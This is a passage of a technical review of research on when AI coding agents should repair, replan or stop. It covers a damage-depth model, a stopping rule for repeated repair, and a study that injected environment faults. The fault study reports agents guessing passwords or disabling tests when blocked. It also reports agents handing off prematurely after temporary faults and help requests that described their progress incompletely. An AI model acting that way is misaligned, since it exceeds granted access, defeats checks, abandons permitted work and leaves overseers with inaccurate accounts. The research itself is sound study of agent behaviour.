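The number of failures doesn't show how much of the plan needs to change. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, proposes a rule based on the extent of the damage instead. The model concerns an agent whose plan breaks while it is carrying it out, for example because an airline has cancelled a flight. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one or give up. The first two options are worth:

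Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σδ_R(d)n

Replan: V − c_P − σδ_P n

The symbols have these meanings:

- *d* is the depth of the damage, which is the share of the remaining steps that are broken or depend on a broken step. It runs from 0 to 1.
- *V* is the value of finishing the task with the best plan still available.
- Δ(d) is the value lost because the repaired plan is worse than that best plan.
- c_R(d) is the cost of working out a repair, and c_P is the cost of working out a new plan.
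- *n* is the number of steps in the remaining plan.
- δ_R(d) and δ_P are the amounts of change per step when the agent repairs or replans.
- σ is the price of each unit of change. It is high if people or other agents are relying on the old plan.

If neither repair nor replanning is worth more than stopping, the agent stops and may ask a person for help. Otherwise, it should repair shallow damage and replan when the damage is deep.

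Suppose σ = 0, c_P = 20, c_R = 10d and Δ = 30d. Repair is then worth V − 40d and replanning V − 20, so repair is better when d is below 0.5. The agent should repair more often if changes are penalized. With σ = 1, n = 10, δ_R = 0.2d and δ_P = 0.8, repair is worth V − 42d and replanning V − 28, which raises the threshold to about 0.67.

We can apply this to bug repair by treating the diagnosis, the fix strategy and the edit as a chain of three steps. A bad edit damages only the last step, so *d* is 1/3. A bad strategy also makes the edit useless, so *d* is 2/3. A wrong diagnosis undermines all three steps, so *d* is 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the executor should correct a bad edit, but a bad strategy or a wrong diagnosis should go back to the planner. If a new plan took 10 units instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 0.25, and even a bad edit would go back to the planner. Unlike Wei's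 fixed order of retry, patch and replan, this rule lets a system skip local patching when the failure clearly affects much of the chain.

### Patch debt and the value of measuring the damage

Repeated repairs can make a plan harder to maintain. Tewari calls the number of repairs since the last fresh plan "patch debt" and assumes that more debt creates a greater ongoing burden. Repair is usually less burdensome than replanning at first, but the agent should replan once the burden of the debt outweighs that advantage. If that burden levels off early enough, it can be best to keep repairing indefinitely.

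The special case in the payments program is an example of such debt, because it would cause double counting if someone later repaired the reader. Undoing each failed edit, as RepairAgent does, at least keeps debt from building up between rounds.

Tewari's model can also be used to decide whether to measure the damage before choosing between repair and replanning. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, suppose *d* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Repair then costs 8 or 32, an average of 20, which is the same as replanning. An agent that measures *d* first can repair at a cost of 8 when *d* is 0.2 and replan at a cost of 20 when it is 0.8, an average of 14 before adding the cost of measuring. Measuring is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 6.

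If *d* could only be 0.6 or 0.9, the agent should replan in either case, so measuring *d* wouldn't change the decision. In bug repair, a quick check of whether the executor followed the plan is most useful when either an execution error or a wrong diagnosis could plausibly have caused the failure.

The model fits bug repair only loosely. It concerns plans that were sound until an outside event broke them, whereas a diagnosis may have been wrong from the start. It also assumes that the agent knows how deep the damage goes, or at least how likely each depth is, but finding the depth is most of the problem after a failed test. The basic version also assumes that replanning produces the best available plan, but a second diagnosis may be no better than the first. An extension allows replanning to fail.

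There is also little evidence for the model beyond its mathematics. Tewari is the only author and works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in artificial intelligence. The manuscript includes no new experiments with agents. It reports 1.6 million numerical checks of its basic model without an error, but these test whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions describe real agents.

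### When another repair may do harm

A failed check doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. If the check is unreliable, the latest patch may already be correct, and another edit could break it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a stopping rule for this situation. Let *b* be the probability that the current answer is right, α the probability that another repair fixes a wrong answer, and β the probability that it spoils a right one. The expected gain from another repair is:

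(1 − b)α − bβ

The gain is positive only if *b*, the system's confidence in its answer, is below α/(α + β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the system should stop once it is at least 75% confident. If β rises to 0.6, it should stop at 33%. The system estimates *b* by checking the answer several times and allowing for how often the checker wrongly accepts or rejects an answer.

This rule adds little when the test is sound. A failure then means *b* is zero, so a system following the rule will try another repair, however unlikely it is to work, unless the system also sets a minimum gain. The rule is more useful when the repair system wrote the test or relies on a language model to review patches.

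Wu and colleagues tested the stopping rule on grade-school maths problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in a stress test that used mismatched prompts. The model's first answers were right 70.0% of the time. Five compulsory rounds of repair reduced this to 11.6%. With the stopping rule, accuracy was 72.2% after an average of 0.72 rounds. The rule was far better than compulsory repair, but its advantage over no repair was not statistically significant.

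Under favourable conditions, five compulsory rounds of repair raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%, while repair with the stopping rule reached 84.5%. The large drop in the stress test therefore shows that bad repairs can do harm, but it doesn't estimate what usually happens.

The rule also needs a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones. With a Llama model that could barely do so, the rule left only 22.3% of answers right, compared with 80.3% for no repair. With the same model, a simpler safeguard left 79.3% right by replacing an answer only if the new one received at least five more of the eight checking votes. A bug-repair system can take a similar precaution by keeping its best patch so far and submitting it if later edits fail.

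### Stopping too late and too early

Sometimes neither the planner nor the executor can make progress because the fault is in the environment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied this by adding faults to the environments of 102 repair tasks that agents could otherwise attempt normally. Some faults were lasting, such as a source folder the agent could not edit. Others were temporary, such as a sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent runs code) that failed twice and then recovered. Eight model configurations attempted the tasks, with up to 80 steps each.

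The agents usually continued too long when only outside help could solve the problem. They had enough evidence of a lasting fault after an average of 7.5 steps, but then made 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs used up all 80 steps. Some agents tried to guess passwords or disable tests, always after they had enough evidence to stop. When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a person, further calls fell to an average of 17.5 and the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%.

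The same tool also led a few agents to give up too soon. In ten runs, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5, the agent handed over the task after a temporary sandbox fault without changing any code. The sandbox would have worked again after two failed calls. All ten patches failed the held-out tests.

Such runs were rare, about ten in 1,600 with temporary faults. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate on these tasks fell from 70.1% to 63.7% with the tool, but the drop was not statistically significant. The agents were also handing the task to a person, which ended the run, so the result doesn't directly measure premature re-diagnosis. But a planner that receives a timeout reported as a failed patch could make a similar mistake by looking for a new cause when the system only needs to rerun the test.

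Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the new tool for stopping, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor that watched for signs of a lasting fault and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, the share of runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the fault and let the agent continue, and its repair success rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. This supports putting at least part of the stopping rule outside the agent that writes the patches.

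The requests for help almost always included the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely. Someone taking over the repair would then have to work out which edits the agent had made and whether it had tested them.
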